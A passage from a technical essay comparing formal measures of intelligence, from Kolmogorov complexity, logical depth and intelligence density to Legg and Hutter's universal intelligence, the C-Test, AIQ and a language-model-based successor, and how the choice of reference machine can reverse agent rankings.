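| People build a city on a meadow | Rises or falls, depending on the level of detail | Yes |
| A machine shreds a library | Rises by billions of bits | No |
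| Someone encrypts a disk | Rises by a few thousand bits at most | Yes, to design the cipher |

The figure for the pond is based on *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, in which Zurek (1989) measures the disorder of a single microstate by K, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it to a chosen accuracy. For a typical microstate, K is close to the ordinary entropy in bits. A kilogram of water gives off about 334,000 joules as it freezes at 273 kelvin, so its entropy falls by about 1,220 joules per kelvin, or 1.3 × 10^26 bits. Altair could accept a freezing pond as an optimizing system, because he doesn't require such a system to contain an agent. But a freezing pond isn't intelligent, so the fall in K can't be a measure of intelligence.

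The paperclip planet fits Altair's idea much better than it fits the rival one. An AI that turned a whole planet into identical paperclips would have to overcome every obstacle, including people. The result would be easy to describe, because the design of one paperclip, the spacing between paperclips and their number would be almost enough. Anyone who measures intelligence by the complexity it creates would have to count this as a negative achievement.

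Neither idea gives a firm answer for the city, because the change in K depends on how finely we describe the world, even though the builders did the same work. If we describe only large objects, K rises, because thousands of different buildings replace a green surface. K may well fall if we describe every blade of grass, since paving the meadow removes an enormous amount of irregular detail.

The shredder is the worst case for the view that intelligence creates complexity. Suppose it cuts the books into 100 million strips and leaves them in a random heap. Describing the heap exactly requires the texts plus about 2.5 billion bits for the order of the strips. The shredder could therefore add more complexity than an author who wrote hundreds of the books.

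Encryption, by contrast, can make a simple disk look complex. A few dozen bits can describe a disk of a trillion zeros. After encryption the disk looks like noise, and no ordinary compression program can shorten its contents, but its K is at most a few thousand bits, enough for the cipher, the key and the instruction to encrypt zeros. An investigator without the key would probably conclude that K had risen by nearly a trillion bits. So K may be impossible to discover even if, as Altair says, it is a fact about the world.

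### A language that contains the goal

Simplicity could still be the right idea if we measured it in a different language. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth defines optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to represent its state in a particular encoding. The encoding gives shorter codes to outcomes the agent likes better. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, and Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, then

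code length of x = log2 Z − u(x).

For eight outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7, the best has a code of about 1 bit and the worst a code of about 8 bits. An agent that replaces the worst outcome with the best shortens the description by 7 bits. Pursuing any goal, whether painting or making paperclips, then counts as simplifying the world, because the outcomes an agent prefers have shorter codes in that agent's own language.

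*Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows why this isn't a new measure. The bits saved are just the utility gained, so doubling every utility doubles the score without changing the agent's choices. The encoding also has to contain the agent's goal, which Altair's suggestion didn't require.

### Depth and pattern

K is highest for pure noise, which few people would call complex in the way a city is. Theorists have proposed many alternatives. Charles Lineweaver declines to unify them in *A simple treatment of complexity* (2013) because he expects the effort to resemble attempts to reduce human intelligence to a single dimension. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to define intelligence by complexity, but two of the alternatives handle some of the hard cases better than K.

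The physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth*, which takes running time into account. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d is at least s bits longer than necessary. Any claim that the object arose in less time than d would contain s bits of arbitrary assumptions. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program copies it out. A table of perfect chess moves would be very deep because the short program that generates it takes an enormous time to run.

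Bennett also proved a *slow growth law*, by which depth cannot increase quickly. Bennett (1994) illustrates the idea with a bottle of sterile nutrient. Bacteria don't suddenly appear in it, although the second law of thermodynamics doesn't prevent this. But a single bacterium, once inside, soon fills the bottle with descendants. A bottle with one bacterium seems far more complex than a sterile one, but only slightly less complex than a full one.

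Measured by depth, the pond gets no credit, since an ice crystal has a short and fast program. The shredder gets hardly any, because a short program could fit the strips back together fairly quickly, so the heap must be almost as deep as the library was. The city is deep, because its shortest program would presumably have to simulate a long history of evolution and invention, but a rainforest is deep too. The paperclip planet is shallow, because a simple program can print paperclips without simulating the AI that made them.

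A more basic problem is that a person is already a very deep object, so by the slow growth law, whatever someone invents in an afternoon can add little to the world's existing depth. Depth measures the computation that went into the world over its whole history. It doesn't isolate what one agent contributed, which a measure of intelligence has to do.

*Effective complexity*, by contrast, leaves out noise. Gell-Mann and Lloyd define it as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, and consider it the closest match to what people ordinarily mean by complexity. One way to make this exact is to describe a set of which the object is a typical member, then give the object's position in that set. The description of the set contains the regularities, and the position contains the accidental details. For a sequence of coin tosses, the set could be all sequences of that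 length, which takes very few bits to describe. A row of zeros also has low effective complexity, while a library has high effective complexity.

Processes without intelligence can also raise this kind of complexity. Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* discusses milk spreading through a cup of coffee. The entropy rises steadily, but the mixture looks most complicated halfway through, when tendrils of milk form without anyone steering them.

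The philosopher James McAllister objected more generally that an object has no unique effective complexity. In a record of air temperatures, a climatologist may treat the yearly cycle as the pattern and the daily ups and downs as noise, while someone planning an outdoor wedding may do the reverse. Céspedes and Fuentes (2019) reply to McAllister in *Effective complexity*, and summarise his argument as the claim that the set of relevant regularities is not unique. McAllister concluded that plain K is the better measure of information content.

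Even without the investigator, effective complexity depends on which set we choose. If the set contains only the object x, every detail counts as a regularity and the effective complexity equals K(x). If the set instead contains every string whose K is no greater than K(x), a few dozen bits can describe the set, while specifying x's position in it takes about K(x) bits. The total is still close to the shortest possible, but the effective complexity is now near zero, and the same method gives a near-zero value for a sonnet or a genome. We can exclude such sets by adding a criterion, but McAllister considers the result arbitrary because it depends on that criterion.

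The encrypted disk illustrates the choice. If it contains a library, someone with the key finds many regularities, while someone without it sees only noise. McAllister, in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, later described a pattern as belonging neither entirely to the world nor entirely to the knower. Effective complexity still has some use, because two investigators with the same interests could agree on a figure. But the objection removes the main attraction of complexity as a measure of intelligence, which was that nobody would have to specify what anyone cares about.

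### Outputs per bit of description

Choi applies complexity to the agent instead of the world. With N for the number of independent outputs a system can give to different inputs, and C for the length of its description, his *intelligence density* is

I = log2 N / C

The independence condition is meant to stop a system from earning credit for repeating itself. Let K(o) be the length of the shortest program that produces output o, and K(o | o′) the length of the shortest program that produces o given output o′. The two outputs are independent if K(o | o′) is about as large as K(o) and K(o′ | o) is about as large as K(o′). Seeing one output then doesn't help anyone predict the other.

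For example, a multiplication table of the hundred products of one-digit numbers takes about 700 bits, so its density is log2(100)/700, or about 0.01. Long multiplication needs the same table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying digits. There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so the method's density is roughly 6.6n/800, which is about 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers.

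Choi says that a system *knows* a domain if its number of independent outputs grows without limit while its description stays the same length. A lookup table can't do this, because it needs a new entry for every answer. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes as a speaker by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. For conversations of 100 words, Choi puts the machine's density at about 10^(-400). Someone who judged the machine only by its replies would miss the difference between memorising and having a method.

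The densities themselves can be misleading. A single logic gate has two outputs and a description of about 4 bits, so it scores 0.25, more than long multiplication scores on numbers of up to 30 digits. Choi replies that the density's growth matters, not its value at any one size. In practice, he would test a system on problems too large for it to have memorised.

But growth is also easy to achieve. A program that repeats whatever it receives might take 10 bits to describe, and it gives unrelated outputs for unrelated inputs, so it satisfies the definition of knowing and has a far higher density than long multiplication. Choi discusses two similar cases. He excludes a pseudo-random number generator because each of its outputs determines the next, but he concedes that a source of true randomness technically passes. He deals with that source by appealing to correctness, which shows whether a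 system directs its capacity at a domain.

The formula doesn't include correctness, and Choi considers this a strength. He regards a system that gives unlimited wrong answers as a powerful but badly calibrated generalizer. What counts as correct depends on the domain. The rules of arithmetic determine whether a product is right, and a patient's condition determines whether a diagnosis is. An evaluator has to judge a reply in conversation, and different groups of evaluators may disagree in matters of taste. Choi treats creativity and hallucination as the same capacity, assessed by different judges.

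The count of independent outputs also depends on the judge. An ordinary compression program would treat "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" as nearly the same output, while a poet might hear two different ones. Choi answers that K determines a correct count, and that better judges come closer to it. But for phrases this short, K depends heavily on the reference machine.

Choi maintains that his measure doesn't need goals, because it captures the capacity that makes achieving them possible. The repeating program is a reason to doubt this, because a large supply of different outputs helps only a system that can pick the right one. Choi also limits his measure to existing mechanisms and leaves out how a system acquires new ones. He regards Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as complementary because it tests whether an agent can come up with a suitable mechanism for each new environment.

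## Universal intelligence: average success over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's measure, *universal intelligence*, scores an agent only by the reward it receives, regardless of how the agent works. To define the measure, they had to specify how an agent interacts with an environment, how much reward it can receive, which environments to include, and how much weight to give each one.

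### Actions, observations and rewards

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give the example of a chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three cells and can press one of three buttons. If it presses the button for the ball's cell, it gets a banana. The ball's position is the observation, the press is the action and the banana is the reward. The ball then appears in a random cell for the next round.

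Experimenters can't explain a task to a chimpanzee, so they convey the goal by rewarding the animal with bananas. Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason, since they can't assume that every machine understands instructions. However, a low score may then mean that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never found out what the task was. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, concede that the universe contains no rewards, so a separate goal system should supply them, but they treat that system as part of the environment for simplicity.

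The signals form a history o1 r1 a1 o2 r2 a2 and so on, where o is an observation, r a reward and a an action. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given the whole history so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. In the chimpanzee's environment, each position of the ball has probability 1/3, and a banana has probability 1 after the correct button and 0 after a wrong one.

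The agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = expected value of r1 + r2 + r3 + ...

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a discount rate by requiring every environment to keep total reward at or below 1. They had considered discounting, but an agent that values each round's reward at 95 per cent of the previous round's hardly plans more than 20 rounds ahead. Any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

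A chess game meets the limit if a win gives a reward of 1 at the end. The chimpanzee's environment doesn't, because it could give out bananas forever. It would meet the limit if round k gave only 2^(-k) of a banana, but the first ten rounds would then account for 99.9 per cent of the reward, and a chimpanzee that needed ten rounds to learn the rule could get almost nothing afterwards. Other environments give most of their reward later, so slow learners can still do well in them.

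### Why simple environments count more

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Without this restriction there would be uncountably many environments, most of them with no finite description, and no computer could run them as a test. A fair coin qualifies even though no program can predict the tosses, because a program can compute the probability of each side, which is a half. Legg and Hutter say that no known law of physics breaks the restriction.

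This still leaves infinitely many environments. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) note in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that these cannot all be weighted equally, because there is no uniform probability distribution over the whole numbers. Any weighting with a finite total must therefore favour some environments, and some finite set of them will always carry at least 99 per cent of the weight.

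Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 is only one of infinitely many rivals to the simple rule that the k-th number is 2k, which gives 10. For any number c, the rule

2k + c(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4)

produces 2, 4, 6, 8, because the second term is zero in the first four places. The fifth number is then 10 + 24c, which can be anything at all. Legg and Hutter's 58 is the case c = 2. The evidence alone doesn't favour 10, so people who answer 10 must be relying on a preference for simple rules.

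Now suppose each rule defines an environment that shows the first four numbers and gives a reward of 1 for correctly guessing the fifth. If we weight two of these environments equally, one where the fifth number is 10 and one where it is 58, both guesses get the same average reward. If we give simpler environments more weight, guessing 10 gets a higher average reward because the rule that produces it is simpler.

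Legg and Hutter wanted this result because they think a measure should reward agents, at least on average, for using Occam's razor correctly. The weighting is therefore open to the complaint about settings, as they chose it partly because it favours behaviour they already regarded as intelligent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give it some independent support by pointing out that a predictor that weights hypotheses by simplicity will eventually discover any regularity in its data. But so will a predictor with a different weighting, as long as it gives every computable pattern some weight, although it will make more mistakes on the patterns to which it gives less.

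The exact weight is 2^(-K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. If we toss a coin for each bit, we get a particular program of n bits with a probability of 2^(-n). Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another, so these probabilities add up to no more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

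An agent's universal intelligence always lies between 0 and 1. It is roughly the reward the agent could expect if we wrote the program for its environment by tossing coins.

### A generalist and a specialist

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist scores 0.6 in each, while a specialist scores 0.2 in the first two and a perfect 1.0 in the third.

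| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's contribution | Specialist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.0750 | 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.6 × 0.03125 = 0.0188 | 0.2 × 0.03125 = 0.0063 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.6 × 0.00098 = 0.0006 | 1.0 × 0.00098 = 0.0010 |
| Total | | 0.094 | 0.032 |

The generalist would also win on a plain average, by 0.60 to 0.47, but the weights widen its lead to almost three to one. The specialist's perfect result hardly matters because it comes in the most complex environment.

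A different specialist, earning 1.0 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, would score 0.125 and beat the generalist. The formula favours breadth only because it spreads the weight over many environments, but in this example the simplest environment has four fifths of it.

How widely the weight is spread in the full sum depends on how many environments there are at each level of complexity. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) groups the sum by these levels and shows that N environments with a complexity of h bits have a combined weight of N × 2^(-h). A single environment of 30 bits has a weight of less than a billionth, but a hundred million of them would have a combined weight of nearly a tenth. Depending on how programs are encoded, the total weight of each level can fall steeply from one level to the next, or so slowly that it looks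 almost flat at first. Complex environments may therefore matter as a group, even though each one adds almost nothing to the sum.

### From random actions to AIXI

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter instead compare simple agents by the regularities each could exploit.

An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. Its score is still above zero, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does.

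Deep Blue also ranks low. If describing chess takes 1,000 bits on the reference machine, perfect play adds at most 2^(-1000) to Deep Blue's score, and Deep Blue can't exploit even the simplest patterns in other environments. It therefore ranks below a basic learner that records the average reward that followed each action after each observation. This learner takes the action with the best average nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

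The basic learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did in the previous round. The learner only needs to alternate, but its table doesn't record previous actions. Legg and Hutter's next agent bases its table on the last two rounds and can learn to alternate.

Even this agent can't plan. In another environment, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide, or climb up in one round and slide down in the next. In round k, resting gives a reward of 2^(-k-4), climbing gives nothing, and sliding gives 2^(-k). Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for two rounds. An agent that looks only at the next reward will stay at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance. An agent that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb, and Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

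These rankings are plausible but less certain than they look. Legg and Hutter argue that the agent with the longer memory can adapt to everything the basic learner can, so it will generally score higher. But the longer-memory agent has a larger table to fill, so it may learn simple patterns more slowly and miss rewards in environments that give them early.

AIXI ranks highest by design, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from a ranking that Hutter had built around it. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history so far, weights each by 2^(-K), and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter have separate evidence of its abilities, including a proof that it eventually performs optimally in every environment where a general agent can. That condition is necessary because no agent can do well in both of two worlds if its first action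 decides everything and the worlds reward opposite actions.

Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would rank on this measure. People should manage the simplest environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter think some learning programs might score almost as well.

### Complex is not the same as difficult

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment that has intricate rules connecting actions to observations but gives full reward whatever the agent does. It is complex because any program for it must contain all the rules, yet it is as easy as possible because even an agent that does nothing receives the maximum reward. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex.

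They still weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. They argue that Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts unrelated to reward.

AIXI and a random agent both earn 1 in this intricate world, so reward here doesn't depend on understanding or effort. The ranking of agents doesn't change, because they all get the same bonus. But an agent's score overstates how much reward it obtained by being intelligent, because the score includes reward it would have received anyway. Subtracting the random agent's score would remove the bonus, much as comparing against a default distribution does for optimization power.

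A fairly short program could present a chess position and reward an agent for naming the side that wins with perfect play, a task that may be far beyond any player. The measure would give this environment more weight than a longer one full of irrelevant detail in which almost any learner succeeds.

In a 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo proposes organising the sum by difficulty instead. He measures an environment's difficulty by the complexity of an acceptable policy, meaning one that earns enough reward. The environment's complexity is roughly an upper limit on its difficulty, because an agent with a complete description of the environment could search for a good policy. The policy can be far simpler than the environment, as in the example of the intricate world.

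He also thinks that the weight 2^(-K) favours easy problems too much. Most test designers would count hard problems at least as much as easy ones. If every difficulty level counts equally, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 20 scores twice as much as one that stops at 10.

This is closer to ordinary testing, but the evaluator has to decide how much reward is enough and how much weight to give each level of difficulty. Suppose one agent never fails an easy task and another does better on hard ones. Hernández-Orallo accepts that which agent scores higher depends on the evaluator's interests.

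### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

Complexity and difficulty coincide when the task is to find the rule behind a sequence, because the same program is both the task and its solution. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this fact in their C-Test, published in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter's formula. The test consists of letter series like those in intelligence tests, but with a calculated difficulty for each item. In the following items from the test, a blank marks the missing letter, and the alphabet starts again after z.

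| Difficulty | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | a, _, a, z, a, y, a | a |
| 9 | a, d, g, j, _ | m |
| 10 | a, x, _, v, w, t, u | y |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ | g |
| 13 | a, y, w, _, w, u, w, u, s | y |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, _ | d |

The item of difficulty 12, for example, interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g.

The difficulty is *Levin's Kt*, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that takes running time into account:

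Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits + log2 of p's running time) among all programs p that print x.

Kt can be interpreted as a measure of how long a search takes. A search that runs all programs in parallel, and gives shorter ones more time, finds the answer after at most about 2^Kt steps, so each extra unit of Kt doubles the work. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once we have found a program with a Kt of 20, we can ignore every program that is longer than 20 bits or runs for more than 2^20 steps, which leaves only a finite number to check.

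A good item also needs a single defensible answer, which the series a, b, b, c, c lacks. If the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If a appears once and every later letter twice, it is d. The two rules are about equally simple, so the C-Test rejects the series. It accepts a series only if every rival rule is clearly more complex than the intended one. Legg and Hutter note that this condition also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

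People who took the C-Test got fewer items right as Kt rose, and their scores correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional intelligence test. This is good evidence that Kt measures something about how difficult people find the items, because nobody had used human results to calculate it. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in general. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small Perl program that did relatively well on many intelligence tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-Test probably covers only part of intelligence, because its items are so similar.

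The designers also chose by hand a small imaginary computer with three registers, a set of difficulty levels, the number of items per level, and the weight of each level in the total. The scoring formula multiplies the success rate at level h by h^e. With e = 0 all levels count the same, and with e = 1 level 14 counts twice as much as level 7.

Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-Test is that the test-taker only watches. They write that success in the world takes "more than an insightful spectator". An agent in an interactive environment has to explore, and its actions affect what it sees next. They regard universal intelligence as extending the C-Test from sequences to such environments. Hernández-Orallo disputes this because the C-Test arranges its items by the difficulty of the solution, which Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't do.

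### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into an interactive test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated programs at random instead of computing K, which for a single 15-symbol program for the C-Test had meant running more than two trillion programs. A program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(-n), so short programs automatically count more, and the agent's score is its average reward over the sample. The disadvantage is that this method gives only the length of one program that produces an environment, not the environment's complexity.

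They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces a random symbol. In each round, a program reads the agent's past actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. The test discards any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round, about one in ten, because there is no general way to tell whether a slow program will ever finish.

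The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign. Legg and Veness ran every program with both values of that bit, which gives random agents a score of zero. This also cancels the effect of a complex environment that gives every agent the maximum reward, because the version with the opposite sign gives every agent the minimum.

They tested six agents, with 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the last, which needed too much computing time. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

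1. Random, which scored zero.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a standard learning program that estimates the long-term value of actions.
4. Q(λ), a more general version of Q(0).
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures.

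Legg and Veness expected this order. MC-AIXI's score also rose when they let it simulate more futures. A longer memory helped too, but with no clear gain beyond a depth of eight.

The agents learned less in shorter trials, and all their scores fell. The other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes a long time to learn. So the rank of the most sophisticated agent depends on the length of the trial, which someone has to choose. Legg and Veness couldn't avoid the choice by limiting the total reward to 1, because there is no practical way to check whether a random program will stay within the limit.

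Legg and Veness also had to choose BF, the 1,000-step limit, the range of rewards and the number of symbols, which they set at five. They repeated the tests with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the step limit. None of these changes made a qualitative difference to the results. However, they are all variations on one machine, which Legg and Veness acknowledge provides only one data point.

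Almost 40 per cent of the sampled environment programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the shortest produced nothing of interest. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. People may do poorly in such environments. When other researchers ran a related test in small environments of three, six or nine states, people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited algorithms better than people.

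Schaul and his co-authors propose using games instead, because people find them meaningful. They replace K with the length of a game's description plus the logarithm of its running time, and draw games at random from a language designed for describing them. Each agent gets a fixed time budget and decides when to stop practising and start being scored. A test that rewarded improvement from early to late attempts would give agents a reason to play badly at first, and this arrangement avoids that. The drawback is a narrower range of environments, since someone has to design the language and decide which games it describes most briefly.

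### Language models as examiners

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published C-test ONE, a successor to the C-Test. The old test ran on a tiny imaginary computer with no knowledge of the world, so the months of the year would be an arbitrary list to it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces that computer with a small language model, and its programs with hints in ordinary English.

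The difficulty of an item is still a form of Kt. The length of a hint is minus log2 of the probability the model gives its wording after reading the sequence, and the running time is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, the model processes to work out the continuation. If the shortest useful hint has a probability of one in a million and the model then needs 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is about 20 + log2(1,024) = 30 bits. If the model can continue the sequence without a hint, only the running time counts.

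Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents the rules, such as taking the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N. The same model then looks for rival rules, such as repeating H, H, L, B, B, C forever, and the test lengthens the visible part of the sequence until no simple rival fits. Finally, the examiner model must continue the sequence correctly when given a hint. Of 151 generated items, 107 gave consistent sequences, 71 of those had no close rival, and 51 passed the final check with Qwen3-14B as the examiner.

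Twelve language models then tried to predict the next five terms of each sequence, with three attempts per sequence. The rank correlation between a sequence's difficulty and the models' success was −0.79. Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time. Ten of the models had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and for these the correlation between that score and ability was 0.76.

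Running time contributed very little to this result. The length of the hint alone gave a correlation of −0.78, and the improbability of the visible part of the sequence gave −0.68. So the experiment supports the general idea that less predictable items are harder, but it hardly tests Levin's way of combining length and time.

The test shows how a weak examiner can set questions for a stronger examinee. Qwen3-14B is far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the twelve, but it only has to confirm an answer with the help of a hint, while the examinee has to find the rule. The test's items range up to 380 bits, and the fitted curve puts GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate below a third at 190 bits and above. The estimates in that range are rough because it contains few items.

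Hernández-Orallo lists the main choices: the items are in English, draw mostly on Western culture, and are all sequences. He considers the use of a language model an advantage because it brings the measure of simplicity close to what people mean by the word. But it also gives up some of the independence from human culture that made the original C-Test attractive. The examiner and the examinees learned from similar text, so part of the correlation may reflect only what is familiar from that text.

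SuperARC, another test from 2026, avoids relying on cultural knowledge by using mostly binary sequences. According to Hernández-Orallo, it doesn't rule out competing continuations of a sequence, and language models mostly responded with programs that print the sequence in full. Neither test is interactive. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, with difficulty measured by the complexity of the solution, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula uses the complexity of the game.

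## The reference machine: how far the choice changes the ranking

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula depend on the reference machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Two people who apply the formula to the same agents but choose different machines may therefore rank different agents first.

### Why prediction is safe

The *invariance theorem* limits how much K can change. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that, for every object x,

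|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python. The translation programs are interpreters, each written in one language to run programs in the other, and c need not exceed the length of the longer interpreter.

This limits how much the choice of reference machine can affect prediction. *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, predicts a sequence by considering every program that fits the digits so far and giving more weight to shorter programs. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's K. Adding 100 bits to K therefore adds a limited number of mistakes, even if the sequence is a billion digits long.

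The predictor recovers from a bad start because evidence reduces the relative weight of wrong programs. Suppose a wrong program starts with 2^100 times the weight of the right one and treats every digit as a coin toss, while the right program predicts each digit with certainty. Each new digit halves the wrong program's relative weight, so the two have equal weight after 100 digits.

The weights in an intelligence measure never get this correction, because the evaluator fixes them before the test. A constant of 100 bits lets an environment's weight rise or fall by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. If the evaluator also rescales the weights to add up to 1, the total can change too, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the limit is then 4^c for a constant of c bits, or about 10^60 for 100 bits.

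### The specialist wins

Much smaller changes can reverse a ranking. In the example with three environments, the generalist earned rewards of 0.6 in each and scored 0.094, while the specialist earned 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 and scored 0.032. Another machine might have a 3-bit program for the specialist's best environment and need 10 bits for the one that was simplest on the original machine.

| Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | Generalist's contribution | Specialist's contribution |
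|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.0188 | 0.0063 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.0750 | 0.1250 |
| Total | | | 0.094 | 0.131 |

The agents behave as before, and no complexity has changed by more than 7 bits, but the specialist now wins. In this example it wins whenever its best environment has more weight than the other two combined. Complexities of 7, 9 and 6 would also make it win, and each differs from the original by only 4 bits, which is less than the length of almost any real translation program.

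### One environment can decide the score

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed how to build a machine that favours any environment we like. If we pick chess, the one-digit program 1 runs the chess environment, which therefore gets a weight of a half. Programs that start with between one and twenty 0s followed by a 1 never finish. If a program starts with twenty-one 0s, the machine deletes them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would.

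The new machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program with 21 extra bits. But all the other environments together now weigh less than a millionth, so an agent's score is almost exactly half its success at chess. Deep Blue ranked below a basic learning program when chess took 1,000 bits to describe, but it ranks far above that program on this machine. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about 1,000 bits.

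In a looser sense, choosing any reference machine means choosing a single environment in which to test every agent, though usually a very mixed one. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that any weighted average of this kind equals, up to a constant factor, an agent's performance in one environment. That environment behaves as if it had been drawn at random at the start, with the weights as the odds. The proof requires that an agent's expected total reward stay between −1 and 1 at every stage.

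### Leike and Hutter's two priors

AIXI's decisions also depend on a reference machine, and AIXI has the highest universal intelligence only if the evaluator uses the same machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine the effects of a bad choice of either machine. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many possible actions and observations, and a discount that keeps the total value of the future finite.

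Their *indifference prior* makes every action look equally good. Suppose only the first 1,000 rounds count and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads the first 1,000 bits of any program, one for each round. If a round's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. Every sequence of bits is equally probable, so the environment is equally likely to receive 0 or 1 whatever the agent does. All policies are then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. If the evaluator uses this machine, all agents get the same score.

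The construction requires a finite lifetime, and the machine has to be built for that lifetime because a longer-lived agent would need a longer list of switches. Every program on the machine is also longer than 1,000 bits. Leike and Hutter consider such a machine unnatural.

The *dogmatic prior* is harder to dismiss, because it works for unlimited lifetimes too. It can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always doing nothing:

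1. Start with the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments.
2. Build a new environment that behaves exactly like this mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever.
3. Choose a small number ε, say 0.01. Give the new environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, or 0.005.

AIXI now gives the threat a probability of about 99 per cent. Obeying never provides evidence against the threat, because the two kinds of environment look identical until AIXI deviates. Deviating has an expected value of less than 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward in the ordinary mixture. So AIXI keeps to the policy as long as the policy has an expected value of more than 0.01.

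Only that last condition lets a far-sighted agent abandon the chosen policy. Suppose the task is to predict binary digits and the chosen policy gets only every third digit right. AIXI with this prior also gets a third right, while random guessing would get half. An agent that considers only the next reward would do well at the same task, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

If the evaluator's reference machine is fixed, an AIXI built on a different machine can have a universal intelligence score as close as we like to the minimum. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, the evaluator can pick a machine on which that policy scores as close as we like to the maximum. If AIXI is fixed, the evaluator can pick a machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1.

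To prove the last result, we find out which action AIXI takes first and build an environment that gives zero reward forever if an agent starts with that action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. We then give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent whose first action is fixed now scores below 0.002 if that action is the same as AIXI's, and above 0.998 if it is different.

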